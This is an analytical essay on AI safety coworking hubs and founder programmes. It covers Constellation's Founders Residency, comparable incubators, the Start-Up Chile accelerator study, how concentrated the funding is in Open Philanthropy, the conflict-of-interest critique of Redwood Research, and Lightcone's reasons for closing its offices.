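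After a week of introductions, each team meets regularly with a Residency Partner, a Constellation staff member who helps with decisions and finds people the team should meet. Around month four, each team has a review of what has changed and what the organization needs next, with about two months left to act on it. Constellation doesn't describe any consequence for a team that has made little progress. There is no curriculum, and founders spend most of their time on their own work.

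Constellation charges the teams nothing, takes no equity and gives them no money. Teams that arrive without funding can get introductions to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. A $250,000 grant would pay four people about $10,400 a month each for the six months, before taxes, and leave nothing for computing. A full team would need a larger grant or a second one soon afterwards.

A solo founder might be better off as a visiting fellow at Constellation, which pays for fellows' housing and travel but does not list either among its benefits for founders. The founder would give up the Residency Partner, the review and the company of other founding teams. That seems a reasonable trade for someone who already knows the funders, but a poor one for a newcomer.

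Constellation bases its case for the residency on Silicon Valley, where engineers, founders and investors were close enough for people, money and ideas to move easily between companies. It also cites economic geographers' work on tacit knowledge, which is what people know from experience but rarely write down. But Roche and colleagues found that start-ups learned mostly from close neighbours, so founders may depend on their Residency Partner to meet people on Constellation's other floors. They have to make those contacts quickly, because Constellation expects most teams to move out after six months, though some may stay connected as affiliates.

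### How Constellation's offer changed

An earlier list of Constellation's programmes includes the Constellation Residency, a year-long salaried position for experienced researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs to pursue their own work. By September 2026, Constellation had removed the residency from its list.

Constellation's incubator served founders at an earlier stage than the Founders Residency did. It accepted "pre-idea entrepreneurs", people who wanted to start an organization but had not decided what it would do, as well as teams still testing a plan. Participants could start at any time, stayed for four months with a possible extension, and had to come in only two days a week. Only founders could take part, not employees. Constellation offered introductions to possible customers and funders, including government bodies and the companies building the most advanced AI.

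| | Incubator | Founders Residency |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Before an idea, or testing one | Idea settled and tested |
| Admission | At any time | One cohort of three to six teams |
| Length | Four months, with possible extension | Six months |
| Who can come | Founders only | Up to four people per organization |
| Time in the office | At least two days a week | At least three days a week on average |
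| Operational support | Advertised | None |

The incubator's results are unknown. Constellation's description of it doesn't include the names of participating organizations or the number of founders who raised money or stayed in business. Constellation was still advertising the incubator in September 2026.

That summer Sean Ahrens wrote in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* that the incubator, which he was helping to run, would soon have a "more ambitious relaunch" to help more new organizations grow. The Founders Residency is probably that relaunch. It lasts longer and requires more of the teams, but it takes at most six, so it will have to run for some time before it has helped many organizations.

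Constellation explains the new focus by saying that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and established organizations have their own networks. Founders in between have a plan and perhaps some money, but lack employees and contacts. Constellation now sends people who are still exploring to its Astra Fellowship, which lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month, according to the *Astra Fellowship* listing. A fellow can therefore receive $42,000 without having a settled plan, while founders who have one get no pay. This makes some sense, since funders are more likely to support a tested plan than a vague ambition.

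Incubating people before they have an idea has also proved difficult elsewhere. *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, written by a member of a team that had moved away from this work, gives several reasons. (X-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Funding was scarce, very talented founders were hard to find, and restricting the programme to AI risk left fewer founders and fewer suitable ideas. The writer thought an incubator's staff should ideally have a lot of incubation experience, and often advised people to found something else before starting an incubator. Constellation may have had similar problems, but it hasn't said so.

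### Other programmes for founders

Catalyze Impact works with people who don't yet have a co-founder. According to its *AI safety incubation program applications open*, applicants can test working with people who have complementary skills before they commit to each other. The program also provides mentors, a stipend for those who ask for one, and introductions to a circle of donors and to investors. The first program, in London in the winter of 2024–25, produced eleven organizations. *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* reports that "a number" of them had received initial funding, but doesn't give the number or the amounts. It also thanks the staff of LISA's offices for their help.

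A list of new organizations is a weak measure of an incubator because it shows only that they were founded. A better measure is how many are still doing useful work after two or three years. Coordinal's founder soon split from the partner they had found through Catalyze, but an early split may be better than a late one, and one case isn't enough to judge whether the matching works.

Seldon Labs, also known as Seldon Lab, runs a San Francisco accelerator for start-ups working on AI security and assurance (checking that AI systems are safe to use). It invests in companies when they join and helps them choose a problem, find customers and raise more money. The first batch worked from Mox and included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon says the companies in that batch raised more than $10 million in total and signed contracts with xAI and Anthropic. It planned a second batch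 of 5 to 10 teams for January to April 2026, and later announced a demo day where several of those teams would pitch to investors.

Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked on Manifund what difference Seldon had made to the first batch. Its co-founder Esben Kran said Seldon had been responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment that the companies wouldn't otherwise have received, which is less than 6% of the $10 million total. He also credited Seldon with making Workshop Labs' funding round succeed, which he said the company had reported independently, and with blocking a predatory investor. If he is right about that round, Seldon's share of the total is higher. He conceded that Seldon had less influence on the companies' strategy because their founders had strong opinions. These are the accelerator's own estimates, made while it was raising money, but they are more useful than the $10 million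 total, which includes any money the companies would have raised anyway.

MATS scheduled the first cohort of its track for founders and field-builders to run from 28 September to 4 December 2026. Ten weeks is little time to start an organization, so the track may work best as preparation for a residency such as Constellation's.

The Generator Residency, which Constellation runs with Kairos, is for generalists, people who manage projects and organizations instead of doing research. Residents pitch projects in the first weeks and spend about three months in total carrying them out. Afterwards the organizers help them find jobs, turn a project into an organization, or hand it to an existing one. The organizers hoped to find jobs within a year for most residents who wanted them. The first cohort's projects included a workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety, a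 shared directory of job candidates, and a weekend event for champion debaters. Other residents worked as chiefs of staff, including one for an organization that Jeff Alstott was starting. Generator may help new organizations more by training the people their founders need to hire than by producing founders.

Project Tailwind is a call for proposals that offers founders funding, but they have to find an office and most of their advice elsewhere. According to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, the grantmaker is also recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days with other organizations. Constellation lets residents take part in Tailwind at the same time, so they can seek funding from Tailwind while getting office space and advice from Constellation.

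| | Stage | Length and place | Money and equity | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Founding and Field-Building track | New founders and field-builders | 10 weeks; Berkeley and London | $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, housing, meals and travel | None yet; first cohort in autumn 2026 |
| Generator Residency | Generalists developing a project | Three months, with a possible three more; Berkeley | Stipend, housing and a project budget | 27 residents in the first cohort |
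| Catalyze Impact | People seeking a co-founder or building a first organization | Pilot in winter 2024–25; London | Stipend on request; introductions to donors and investors | Eleven organizations, some with initial funding |
| Seldon Labs | Early companies | About four months for the second batch; San Francisco | Invests in each company | First batch raised over $10 million |
| Project Tailwind | From an idea to a large organization | Grants for 9 to 36 months at the first two stages; no fixed place | $200,000 to over $200 million | None yet; first call |

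### Non-profit or company

Founders also have to choose between a company and a non-profit, and programmes differ in which they accept. Seldon takes only companies. Catalyze's pilot accepted both. Constellation also accepts both, although most of its residents are non-profits. A non-profit can do research that nobody would buy but depends on grants, while a company can sell its work and approach investors. *AI safety and entrepreneurship*, a resource list on LessWrong, names several investment funds with an interest in safety, including Lionheart Ventures, Juniper Ventures and the Safe AI Fund.

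Through Tailwind, Coefficient Giving will make a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million, for 9 to 18 months, to founders who haven't yet set up a legal entity. If the work is going well, they can apply within three months for a second grant of $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months, which requires a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor. Founders can therefore find out whether anyone would pay for their work before deciding whether to form a company, which could spare them a later conversion like Apollo's.

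Coefficient Giving prefers to fund non-profits. It will consider public benefit corporations with a charitable purpose, but warns that funding a for-profit adds time and complexity. It doesn't expect to fund ordinary companies, but it can refer promising ones to investors it knows if the founders agree. It also recommends that some applicants propose a new team inside an existing organization, as METR began inside ARC, so that they don't have to set up payroll and management for a project that may not last.

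The main danger for a company is that its customers want something other than safety. Seldon lists drift away from safety-critical problems among the ways its second batch could fail. It helped companies in its first batch become public benefit corporations, which gives their directors a stated purpose to cite when an investor wants to change direction. But a company that has no sales still has to change direction or close, even if its purpose is good.

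### What Start-Up Chile found

None of these programmes has compared its founders with similar people it turned away. Economists have made this comparison for Start-Up Chile, an accelerator that the Chilean government launched in 2010. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance*, followed 3,258 start-ups that applied to seven cohorts, of which 616 took part. Every participant received about $40,000 in equity-free funding and a place in a shared office for six months. After two months, participants could compete for extra help in an "entrepreneurship school".

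This allowed two separate tests. The first was whether cash and coworking space helped on their own. Expert judges scored the applications, and Start-Up Chile generally took the top 100 in each round. Applicants didn't know who their judges were or how they ranked, so they couldn't manipulate their scores to land just above the cutoff. The study could therefore compare start-ups on either side of the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design.

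The line wasn't absolute. Some successful applicants declined, and the government admitted some that ranked lower. Finishing above it raised the probability of taking part by about 17 percentage points. The study therefore used two equations:

Joined = δ + γ Above + f(Rank − Cutoff) + X + ε

Outcome = π + β Joined + f(Rank − Cutoff) + X + u

The variable Above is 1 for start-ups that finished above the line and 0 for the rest. The function f accounts for better-ranked start-ups doing better whether or not they join, and X covers characteristics such as the founder's age and whether the start-up had already raised capital. γ is the jump in participation at the line, and β is the effect of joining. In the simplest case, β is the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in participation. The same calculation could measure the effect of MATS.

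The second test did the same for the school. Start-Up Chile had no official pass mark for the pitching competition, but only 8% of start-ups scoring 3.1 to 3.5 got in, compared with 54% of those scoring 3.6 to 4.0. Staff confirmed that they usually rejected anyone below 3.6. This sample was much smaller, with 276 competitors, 59 of whom entered the school.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that cash and coworking space alone affected fundraising, size or survival. Within 4.75 years, adding the school increased the probability of securing more finance by 21%, roughly tripled the average amount raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8. These averages include start-ups that raised nothing or had no employees.

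Cash and desks may have helped even though the study found no effect. Dividing by a jump of only 17 points multiplies any noise in the outcomes about sixfold, compared with about twofold for the school. The first test had almost 12 times as many start-ups, which could roughly make up for this if the outcomes were equally variable. But the data on applicants were thin and came largely from sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook. Only 9% of applicants answered the researchers' survey, while 72% of participants answered a later one.

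Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research, which is a reason for caution about the favourable result for the school. But a biased insider would probably not have wanted to report that the programme's main offer had no detectable effect.

### How far the result applies to AI safety

The Chilean school did little formal teaching, so its result need not count against a residency with no curriculum. Its start-ups met for half an hour each month with staff, other founders and industry experts, and had to set goals and account for their progress. They also represented the programme at events and met prominent visitors, such as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Constellation's Residency Partner, month-four review and introductions are much closer to this support than to the cash and desks that had no measurable effect.

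It is unclear which part of the school mattered. An earlier draft, *Business Accelerators and New-Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2015), suggested that start-ups gained from mentors' contacts and from having someone hold them to account. But if the monthly meetings ended with the six-month programme, each start-up had about four, or two hours of advice, which seems unlikely to triple the money a company raises. Start-Up Chile also advertised the chosen companies on its website and in news releases, and investors may have treated selection as a sign of quality.

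In AI safety, a few grantmakers supply much of the money and many of them know Constellation's staff, so a place among three to six teams could help a group raise money without making its research any better. If the grantmakers' budgets were fixed, that money would otherwise have gone to other groups. To learn whether its advice was useful, a hub would have to look at what the teams did differently, such as avoiding a bad hire or dropping a project.

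The study's outcomes also fit research non-profits poorly. More money and employees usually mean a start-up is doing well, because investors expect to sell their shares at a profit and customers can refuse to buy. A research group can raise several million dollars, hire twenty people and still study the wrong problem. The results apply better to Seldon's companies, though Seldon also wants them to reduce catastrophic risk, which fundraising doesn't measure.

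The founders differ as well. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee consider their findings most relevant to programmes that attract young founders with early-stage businesses. Only about half of Start-Up Chile's applicants had a prototype or were developing one. They were closer to the founders in Catalyze's pilot or Constellation's old incubator than to the Founders Residency's teams, which should already have had plenty of advice on their plans. Kran found that founders at Seldon often kept to their own strategies, which also suggests that advice has less effect once people have made up their minds.

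The finding about desks may be the least applicable to alignment hubs. Start-Up Chile put companies from many industries in one office, while a hub selects people who work on related problems and may want to hire or advise one another. A desk at Constellation could therefore be worth more than one in Santiago, even without a programme. However, Start-Up Chile also gave everyone $40,000, while Constellation gives its founders no money.

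Constellation couldn't repeat the study soon, because even with six teams in every cohort, it would need ten cohorts to match the 59 start-ups in the Chilean school. But it could keep records of accepted and rejected teams from the first cohort on. It could score every application before the interviews, and ask rejected teams two years later what they had built and whom they had hired. This would cost little compared with running seven floors.

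## Who pays for the hubs and their tenants

Open Philanthropy is the largest known donor to both Constellation and LISA, and it has also funded many of the groups inside them. According to its grant records, it has given $22.95 million to Constellation and about $3.2 million to LISA. A hub can depend on one funder more than its accounts suggest, because tenants may pay their rent out of grants from the same funder.

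### The grants

The June 2023 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* paid for an office. Two other grants, totalling $16.75 million, funded Constellation's programmes and related operating expenses, including research and alignment workshops. Open Philanthropy also gave $3.2 million in general support some time after June 2023. Nearly three-quarters of the money was for programmes and related expenses, which fits Constellation's growth from an office provider into an organization that runs fellowships and residencies.

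Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* lists three smaller grants to LISA. One was specifically for its coworking space, and at least one of the first two dates from July 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*, part of a database that copies the funder's grant records, also lists two grants to Lightcone Infrastructure.

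| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $4.5 million | General support |
| June 2023 | Constellation, then part of Redwood | $3 million | Office |
| October 2023 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $3 million | General support |
| After June 2023, by 2025 | Constellation | $3.2 million | General support |
| By 2025 | Constellation | $16.75 million in two grants | Programmes and operating expenses |
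| Apparently by July 2024 | LISA | £640,000 ($821,248) over two years | Coworking space |
| Apparently by July 2024 | LISA | £563,600 ($739,105) | General support |
| March 2025 | LISA | £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) | General support |

Lightcone could spend its grants on LessWrong and its other projects as well as the offices, and it had already closed the offices when the second grant came. Constellation received more than the table shows, because Redwood had paid for it out of Redwood's own grants before June 2023. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, said about a third of the $20 million Redwood had received from Open Philanthropy was for Constellation. That third brings Open Philanthropy's total for Constellation close to $30 million.

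The March 2025 grant would have covered LISA's most basic budget for about 16 months if LISA had no other income. LISA has presumably found more money since then, from its members, another grant or both.

### What Constellation's accounts show

Constellation started as a separate organization with $4,341,360 transferred from Redwood, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a profile based on Constellation's first tax filing, for 2023. The transfer included a grant that Redwood could spend only on Constellation, presumably the $3 million from June, and other assets that belonged to the new organization. Constellation has been tax-exempt in its own right since January 2024, according to Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*.

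The transfer made up 73% of Constellation's 2023 revenue. Another 9%, or about $554,000, came from other donors not named in the profile. Almost all the rest was $1,062,306 in programme-service income, which is money a charity earns from its own activities. For a hub, this is probably mostly desk fees.

Because a one-off transfer distorts a year's revenue, comparing fees with spending better shows how much a hub depends on them. Constellation spent $2,812,000 in 2023. If all its programme-service income came from tenants, they covered about 38% of that.

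Constellation was much larger by the end of 2024. Lucido Data's *CONSTELLATION RESEARCH CENTER INC* lists its revenue for the year as $12.6 million, and Holdings lists it as $13.1 million. Both list its assets as $18.3 million, up from about $4.5 million at the end of 2023. That $13.8 million increase is more than Constellation could have saved from the year's revenue, even if it had spent nothing. Some of the assets must have come with matching liabilities, possibly from a long lease or from a grant that Constellation had received but would have to return if it failed to meet the conditions. The $18.3 million therefore shouldn't be read as savings that could keep the hub open without its main funder.

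AI companies may be another source of income. Some Constellation staff support the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship, but Constellation doesn't say whether the companies pay for this. If they do, Constellation depends less on philanthropy, but it also has financial ties to companies whose models some of its residents study.

None of the hubs' known grants came from a government, though some research groups have received government money, such as Timaeus, which had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. While Redwood ran Constellation, it had philanthropic donors besides Open Philanthropy. It received $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It was also due $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund, which would have made it less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but the fund collapsed before paying.

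### How rent hides a funder's share

Suppose a hub gets 60% of its income directly from funder A and the other 40% from its tenants. Its accounts show that it depends on A for 60%. But if the tenants get 70% of their own money from A, then 70% of the rent can also be traced to A:

Share traceable to A = direct share + (tenants' share × A's share of tenants' money)

= 60% + (40% × 70%) = 88%

Only 12% of the hub's income comes from anyone other than funder A. A hub that accepts no grants can also depend heavily on one funder. FAR Labs, for example, aims to cover its costs from members' fees. If it did so, and its members got 70% of their money from A, then 70% of its income would trace to A even if A had never given it a grant.

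The 70% has to be weighted by how much rent each tenant pays. For example, the 40% could come from a large tenant that pays 30 points and gets 90% of its money from A, and a small tenant that pays 10 points and gets 10% from A. Together they pass on 27 + 1 = 28 points, so the total is still 88%. A simple average of the two tenants would give 50%, and a total of only 80%. This mistake is easy to make when a hub has one large anchor organization and many small members.

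If A stopped giving, the hub could lose more or less than the traceable share of 88%. It would lose less if tenants cut other spending before giving up their desks. But a tenant that lost 70% of its budget would probably have to close, and would then stop paying the other 30% of its rent too. If most tenants closed, the hub would lose nearly all its income.

It also matters whether A funds the tenants or pays the hub directly. Tenants that receive grants can choose a cheaper office, so the hub has to offer something they want. If A pays the hub directly, the hub can stay open for at least a while with A's approval, even when its tenants are unhappy. Two hubs that each get 88% of their income from A, directly or through tenants, could therefore have quite different reasons to listen to their members.

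The 2023 accounts allow a rough estimate of how much of Constellation's funding came from Open Philanthropy, either directly or through tenants. If Open Philanthropy covered 62% of Constellation's costs and tenants covered the other 38%, and tenants got 70% of their money from Open Philanthropy, its total share would be about 89%. The result depends heavily on the 70%, which is only an assumption. With 30% the share would be 73%, and with 90% it would be 96%. Constellation also had some other donors, which would lower all three figures. Constellation could find the actual share by asking each tenant what proportion of its budget comes from Open Philanthropy, and could publish only the combined result.

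A funder's support for a hub and its tenant can overlap closely, as with LISA and ARENA. Open Philanthropy supported both in July 2024. It then gave ARENA £845,790 in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and gave LISA its largest grant two months later. Both 2025 grants came from the part of Open Philanthropy that tries to bring more people and organizations into work on catastrophic risks.

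The amount ARENA pays LISA is unknown. If ARENA rented 20 hot desks all year at the published price, it would pay £108,000, or £90,000 without VAT. LISA would record the £90,000 as earned income, even if all of it came from ARENA's grant. The £108,000 would equal about 13% of the January grant, so a funder could support a hub substantially through its tenants without giving the hub a grant.

Fellows at LISA in MATS's 2024 extension received individual invoices for their desks and generally got their funding from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. Some of LISA's fees that year therefore almost certainly came from Open Philanthropy grants, although MATS hasn't published the total.

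Tenants can also become less dependent on grants over time. Apollo received its first large grant from Open Philanthropy but now has customers and investors, and Leap Labs has raised venture capital. If either company paid a desk fee today, much less of the money would come from Open Philanthropy than in 2023. Most new research groups haven't reached that stage, so a hub that replaces successful tenants with young ones may become more dependent on grants again.

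### The 2023 critique of Redwood Research

At the end of March 2023, about two months before the $3 million grant for Constellation, an anonymous group published a critique of Redwood Research, which still ran Constellation. The group included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience, and others who had spent a lot of time in the Bay Area community. The group stayed anonymous because they thought signing their names would be professionally unwise. They had shown Redwood a draft before publishing, and warned readers not to assume they were completely unbiased.

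The critics described several close ties between Redwood and its largest donor, Open Philanthropy. A co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy sat on Redwood's four-member board. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with a different grantmaker there. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked in Constellation, in space that Open Philanthropy rented from Redwood.

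Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10 million in 2021, when it had little to show beyond its founders' reputations, and another $10 million in 2022. Critics considered Redwood's research underwhelming for the money. They suspected that poorly controlled conflicts of interest partly explained the funding, and thought these conflicts might also keep Open Philanthropy from judging the results fairly.

To show how generous Redwood's funding was, the critics compared it with that of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley that received about $3 million a year. They put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times as much, but that figure seems to include the third of Redwood's money that paid for Constellation. Without that third, Redwood had about $6.6 million a year for its own work, or 2.2 times as much as the Berkeley group. The critics acknowledged that a comparison by headcount was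 more favorable to Redwood, because only about half of the Berkeley group's researchers worked on the most extreme risks.

Thomas replied that he shared many of the critics' concerns but had important disagreements with parts of the critique. He agreed that Redwood wasn't producing enough research and attributed this largely to its structure and management. He also objected to counting $20 million as the cost of the research, since about a third was for Constellation. The critics edited their post to make this clearer and suggested that readers use $14 million instead.

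Another reader was surprised that Redwood hadn't responded to the points about conflicts of interest. Bill Zito, who helped run Constellation, expected to say more once the critics published a planned follow-up about the office. He also responded to complaints that some people felt pressure to conform at Constellation by saying that it cared about being welcoming.

One commenter defended the board seat. Investors commonly take seats on the boards of companies they fund, and after FTX collapsed, people criticized its investors for not having done so. A seat lets a funder see the accounts and object to bad decisions. But the same person shouldn't act as both director and grantmaker when the grantee asks for more money. A director is supposed to act in the organization's interest, which usually means wanting the grant, while a grantmaker has to consider whether somebody else could use the money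 better.

The personal relationships are harder to defend because they give the funder no formal oversight. Whether they affected the grants depends on when they began, who approved the money, and whether the grantmakers involved stayed out of the decision. A commenter asked for this information, which the critique didn't contain. The critics identified serious conflicts of interest but couldn't show that Redwood would have received less funding without them.

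### What changed afterwards

Separating Constellation from Redwood removed one conflict, because a funder could then support either one without supporting both. Their leadership still overlapped, because Nate Thomas chaired Redwood's board while serving as Constellation's chief executive, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. He has since left the Constellation post.

Constellation still has personal links to its main funder, Coefficient Giving, where its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, used to work. Moving from a funder to a group it supports is common in a small field, and former employees of the funder have no vote on its grants.

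A current grantmaker on the hub's board would be a more direct conflict, and the filings raise that possibility. Lucido Data lists an unpaid Eli Rose in Constellation's 2023 and 2024 filings. MATS's *Benjamin Chang* describes an Eli Rose who was formerly a programme director for AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving. They may be the same person, but the listing doesn't give a role at Constellation. Even if they are, Rose may have stayed out of decisions about Constellation's grants. Constellation could clear this up by adding its directors to the staff list on its website, along with any rules they follow when a funder or tenant has a conflict.

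LISA's governance is easier to examine because the Charity Commission publishes the names of its trustees. Kidd co-directs MATS, which has used LISA for its fellows, so he has an interest on both sides when LISA decides how much to charge MATS or how much space to give it. Gleave runs an organization that could compete with LISA for the same grants. Charles Ciumei KC, a senior barrister, chairs the six-member board. The other four trustees should be enough to make such decisions without Kidd or Gleave, provided they don't have similar ties.

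### Grantmakers in the building

Grantmakers who work at Constellation can ask researchers about their work before they formally apply for funding, hear what other residents think of it, and notice early when a team is in trouble. This was especially useful for judging grants to Redwood, which hadn't published much of its research.

Private access can also leave everyone else with weaker evidence. The critics argued that Redwood had little reason to write up its work for outside funders because Open Philanthropy already knew its plans. If other donors can't judge a group, they are less likely to support it, and the group becomes more dependent on the funder that can. The grantmaker may also hear mostly from people who like the project, and may find it awkward to turn down someone they will see the next day.

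In the discussion under the critique, Neel Nanda argued that Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but lacked the time and knowledge to judge proposals. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, answered that Redwood had used up grantmakers' time too. He was disappointed that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded several academics he considered obvious choices, and suspected a bias against academia.

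An Open Philanthropy employee said Steinhardt had sent suggestions in November and December 2022. The employee had been busy with groups that lost money in the FTX collapse, then moved on to larger grants and other work. They hadn't decided against any of the academics but admitted that at least some of them should have heard sooner.

The FTX emergency reasonably explains part of the delay, and there is no evidence that Constellation's residents took the academics' place. But when grantmakers have so little time, applicants they already know have an advantage. A resident can explain a proposal in person, while an academic elsewhere has to wait for someone to read an email, so the resident may get a decision months earlier even if the funder applies the same standard to both.

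The funder could test for favouritism by comparing its borderline grants, the ones it almost rejected. If borderline projects by residents succeed 35% of the time and those by outsiders succeed 60% of the time, the funder has probably set a lower bar for residents. Comparing all the grants would be misleading, because residents might include several outstanding groups that any funder would support. Somebody outside the building also needs to judge success, or the same friendships could influence the results.

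When Open Philanthropy funded Leap Labs, it relied mainly on an outside adviser's recommendation. A grantmaker who works at Constellation could likewise write down what they know about an applicant and leave the decision to a colleague who doesn't work there. The colleague would still depend on the grantmaker's account, so a second opinion from outside the hub would help. Getting one would take more time when time is already short, but it seems worthwhile for a grant of several million dollars.

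Open Philanthropy disclosed in its June 2023 grant record that some of its staff worked from Constellation, but it didn't mention any payments for their space. If it paid the same rate as other tenants, it was buying office space. If it paid more, part of the rent was in effect a grant, and if it paid less, Redwood was subsidizing its own funder.

Coefficient Giving also appears to support academics far from the main hubs. In December 2025, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for a team in Canada working on safer AI systems. The grant shows that researchers don't have to work near a grantmaker to get funding, but one grant can't show whether people outside the hubs now get equal treatment.

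### How much of the field one funder supports

Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety funding is harder to establish than its importance to particular hubs. The University of Waterloo reports that Coefficient Giving has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014, but that total includes global health, biosecurity and other causes. The share also depends on what counts as AI safety funding.

Suppose the largest funder gives $150 million a year, other philanthropists give $50 million, governments spend another $50 million, and AI companies spend $250 million on their own safety teams. These numbers are invented to show how much the funder's share depends on which money is counted. The funder supplies 75% of the philanthropic money, 60% of the money from outside the companies, and 30% of the total. A small non-profit at LISA can't apply for a company's internal budget, so the first two percentages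 describe its position better than the third.

Adding up every organization's revenue would overstate total funding because some money would be counted twice. The money Redwood transferred to Constellation would count as revenue for both organizations, and the part of a tenant's grant spent on rent would count for both the tenant and the hub. A reliable estimate has to count each grant when it first enters the field and leave out later payments between organizations.

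New money has come from Schmidt Sciences' AI safety science programme, some Manifund regrantors who now contribute their own money, and investors in companies such as Apollo. By far the largest example is Resolution's reported $160 million, more than five times what Open Philanthropy is known to have given Constellation. That report doesn't include the source of Resolution's money, so Coefficient Giving could be among the funders.

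These new sources don't necessarily reduce the share of funding that comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, because it has been expanding too. If its grants doubled from $100 million to $200 million while everyone else's doubled from $50 million to $100 million, its share would stay at two-thirds. Through Project Tailwind, it is prepared to give a single organization more than $200 million, and a few awards of that size could exceed the combined grants of many smaller donors.

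Who funds a hub's tenants matters more to the hub than how many donors the field has. Resolution plans to have its own office, so its funding may do little for Constellation's rent. Ten small tenants funded by ten different donors would make a hub financially safer than one rich organization with an office nearby.

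## Whether hubs narrowed the field's people, ideas and places

Critics believe that people in AI safety have too much in common, including their friends, their research ideas and the cities they live in. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a hub can cause one problem without the others. A new office in Singapore, for example, lets people work there but may mostly admit people who already know someone in Berkeley. Residents who share a funder, or whose office is hard to get into, may still disagree with one another.

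### Why Lightcone closed its offices

The most detailed criticism of a hub came from Habryka and Pace, two of the people who ran it. Lightcone published the messages in which they explained the closure to members. Habryka had assumed the offices were valuable because the network around them was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. That network included EA, the alignment field and the rationality community, which had grown up around LessWrong. By January 2023 he thought the risk of doing harm by helping the network grow was too high to justify the effort and money.

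Much of his doubt was about the network's effect on AI. He thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that talking about the dangers of powerful AI had made more people want to build it. He also saw FTX as a somewhat extreme case of habits he found elsewhere in EA, including a poor relationship to honesty. If he was right, an office that helped these people get more done would have made things worse.

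Habryka had written down other worries in October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed, some about the offices. He thought inner circles had become a much bigger problem since Lightcone and Constellation appeared and brought more money and status. Although he was well connected, he had begun to worry about missing out on some important group. He wrote that giving in to the pressure to exclude slightly awkward people was "probably a terrible mistake".

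Many alignment researchers had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in that environment, and that their ideas improved once they left Berkeley or kept some distance from the core of the community. When a reader asked why, he mainly blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules, in which people felt they had to hold certain views to seem sensible, especially when funding became scarcer after FTX collapsed. But he didn't know whether anyone's work had really improved after leaving. He also considered that some of his own unhappiness might simply come from missing how his social world used to be, as it was becoming more professional.

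Pace had similar complaints about the field. He saw little innovation and a lot of bad politics, and thought people were too quick to treat anyone who showed some intelligence as a great researcher for newcomers to learn from. By his count, fewer than a dozen people had done really great work. He remembered someone who joined the offices while looking for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or the next Paul Christiano. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they said they didn't know much about him and were repeating a colleague's phrase.

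Readers and residents disputed parts of this. The resident who reported learning three times as fast at Lightcone was sad that the offices closed but took no position on whether closing them was right. Another commenter had become far more optimistic about AI and argued that Habryka and Pace had done a lot of good. A third questioned Habryka's claim that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field look legitimate, and guessed that the share was 10 to 20%. They disagreed partly over whom to count, since Habryka included people at Anthropic who were building models.

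One reader wondered what the closure would change, because within a few weeks the tenant organizations had apparently raised money from Lightcone's funders for a new office. If so, Lightcone's withdrawal did little to shrink the network.

Around the start of 2025, another reader asked why a team that had feared its offices were harmful was now making Lighthaven a priority. A team member replied that it was "a lot more curated, and a lot less insular". Lighthaven had far fewer permanent residents, all of whom the team felt good about supporting, and its large events brought in people from neighbouring communities. The team still believed in working in person and regretted only the network it had invested in. Lightcone had therefore become more selective about long-term residents while opening short visits to a wider range of people, an approach that a hub with a hundred desks to fill would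 find hard to copy.

### Who gets in

Pace's messages also give the frankest account of how a hub chose its members. Lightcone invited people whose work on existential risk the team respected, as well as people and organizations in good standing in EA. Widely read research and major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX each counted towards good standing. The team kept out people who had broken important norms, such as by lying, and people many others would find frightening or very unpleasant to work beside. In the year before the messages, good standing had mattered most in Pace's decisions.

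A grant could therefore help someone get a desk, which could bring them closer to the people who made the next grant. This is good evidence that Lightcone selected through an existing network. But Pace objected that the offices had let in too many people, including some he thought had come mainly for a well-paid job. He wanted stricter admissions based on the team's own judgment of each person. That would have kept out some careerists, but probably also some good researchers whom nobody on the team had met.

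A member of the Lightcone team wrote that he also regularly tried to welcome people from places with few connections to the network, such as the first person from a particular country or organization to join EA, even when he wasn't excited about their work. He did this because he thought the movement needed better links between its members, so the practice would have done less for someone outside EA.

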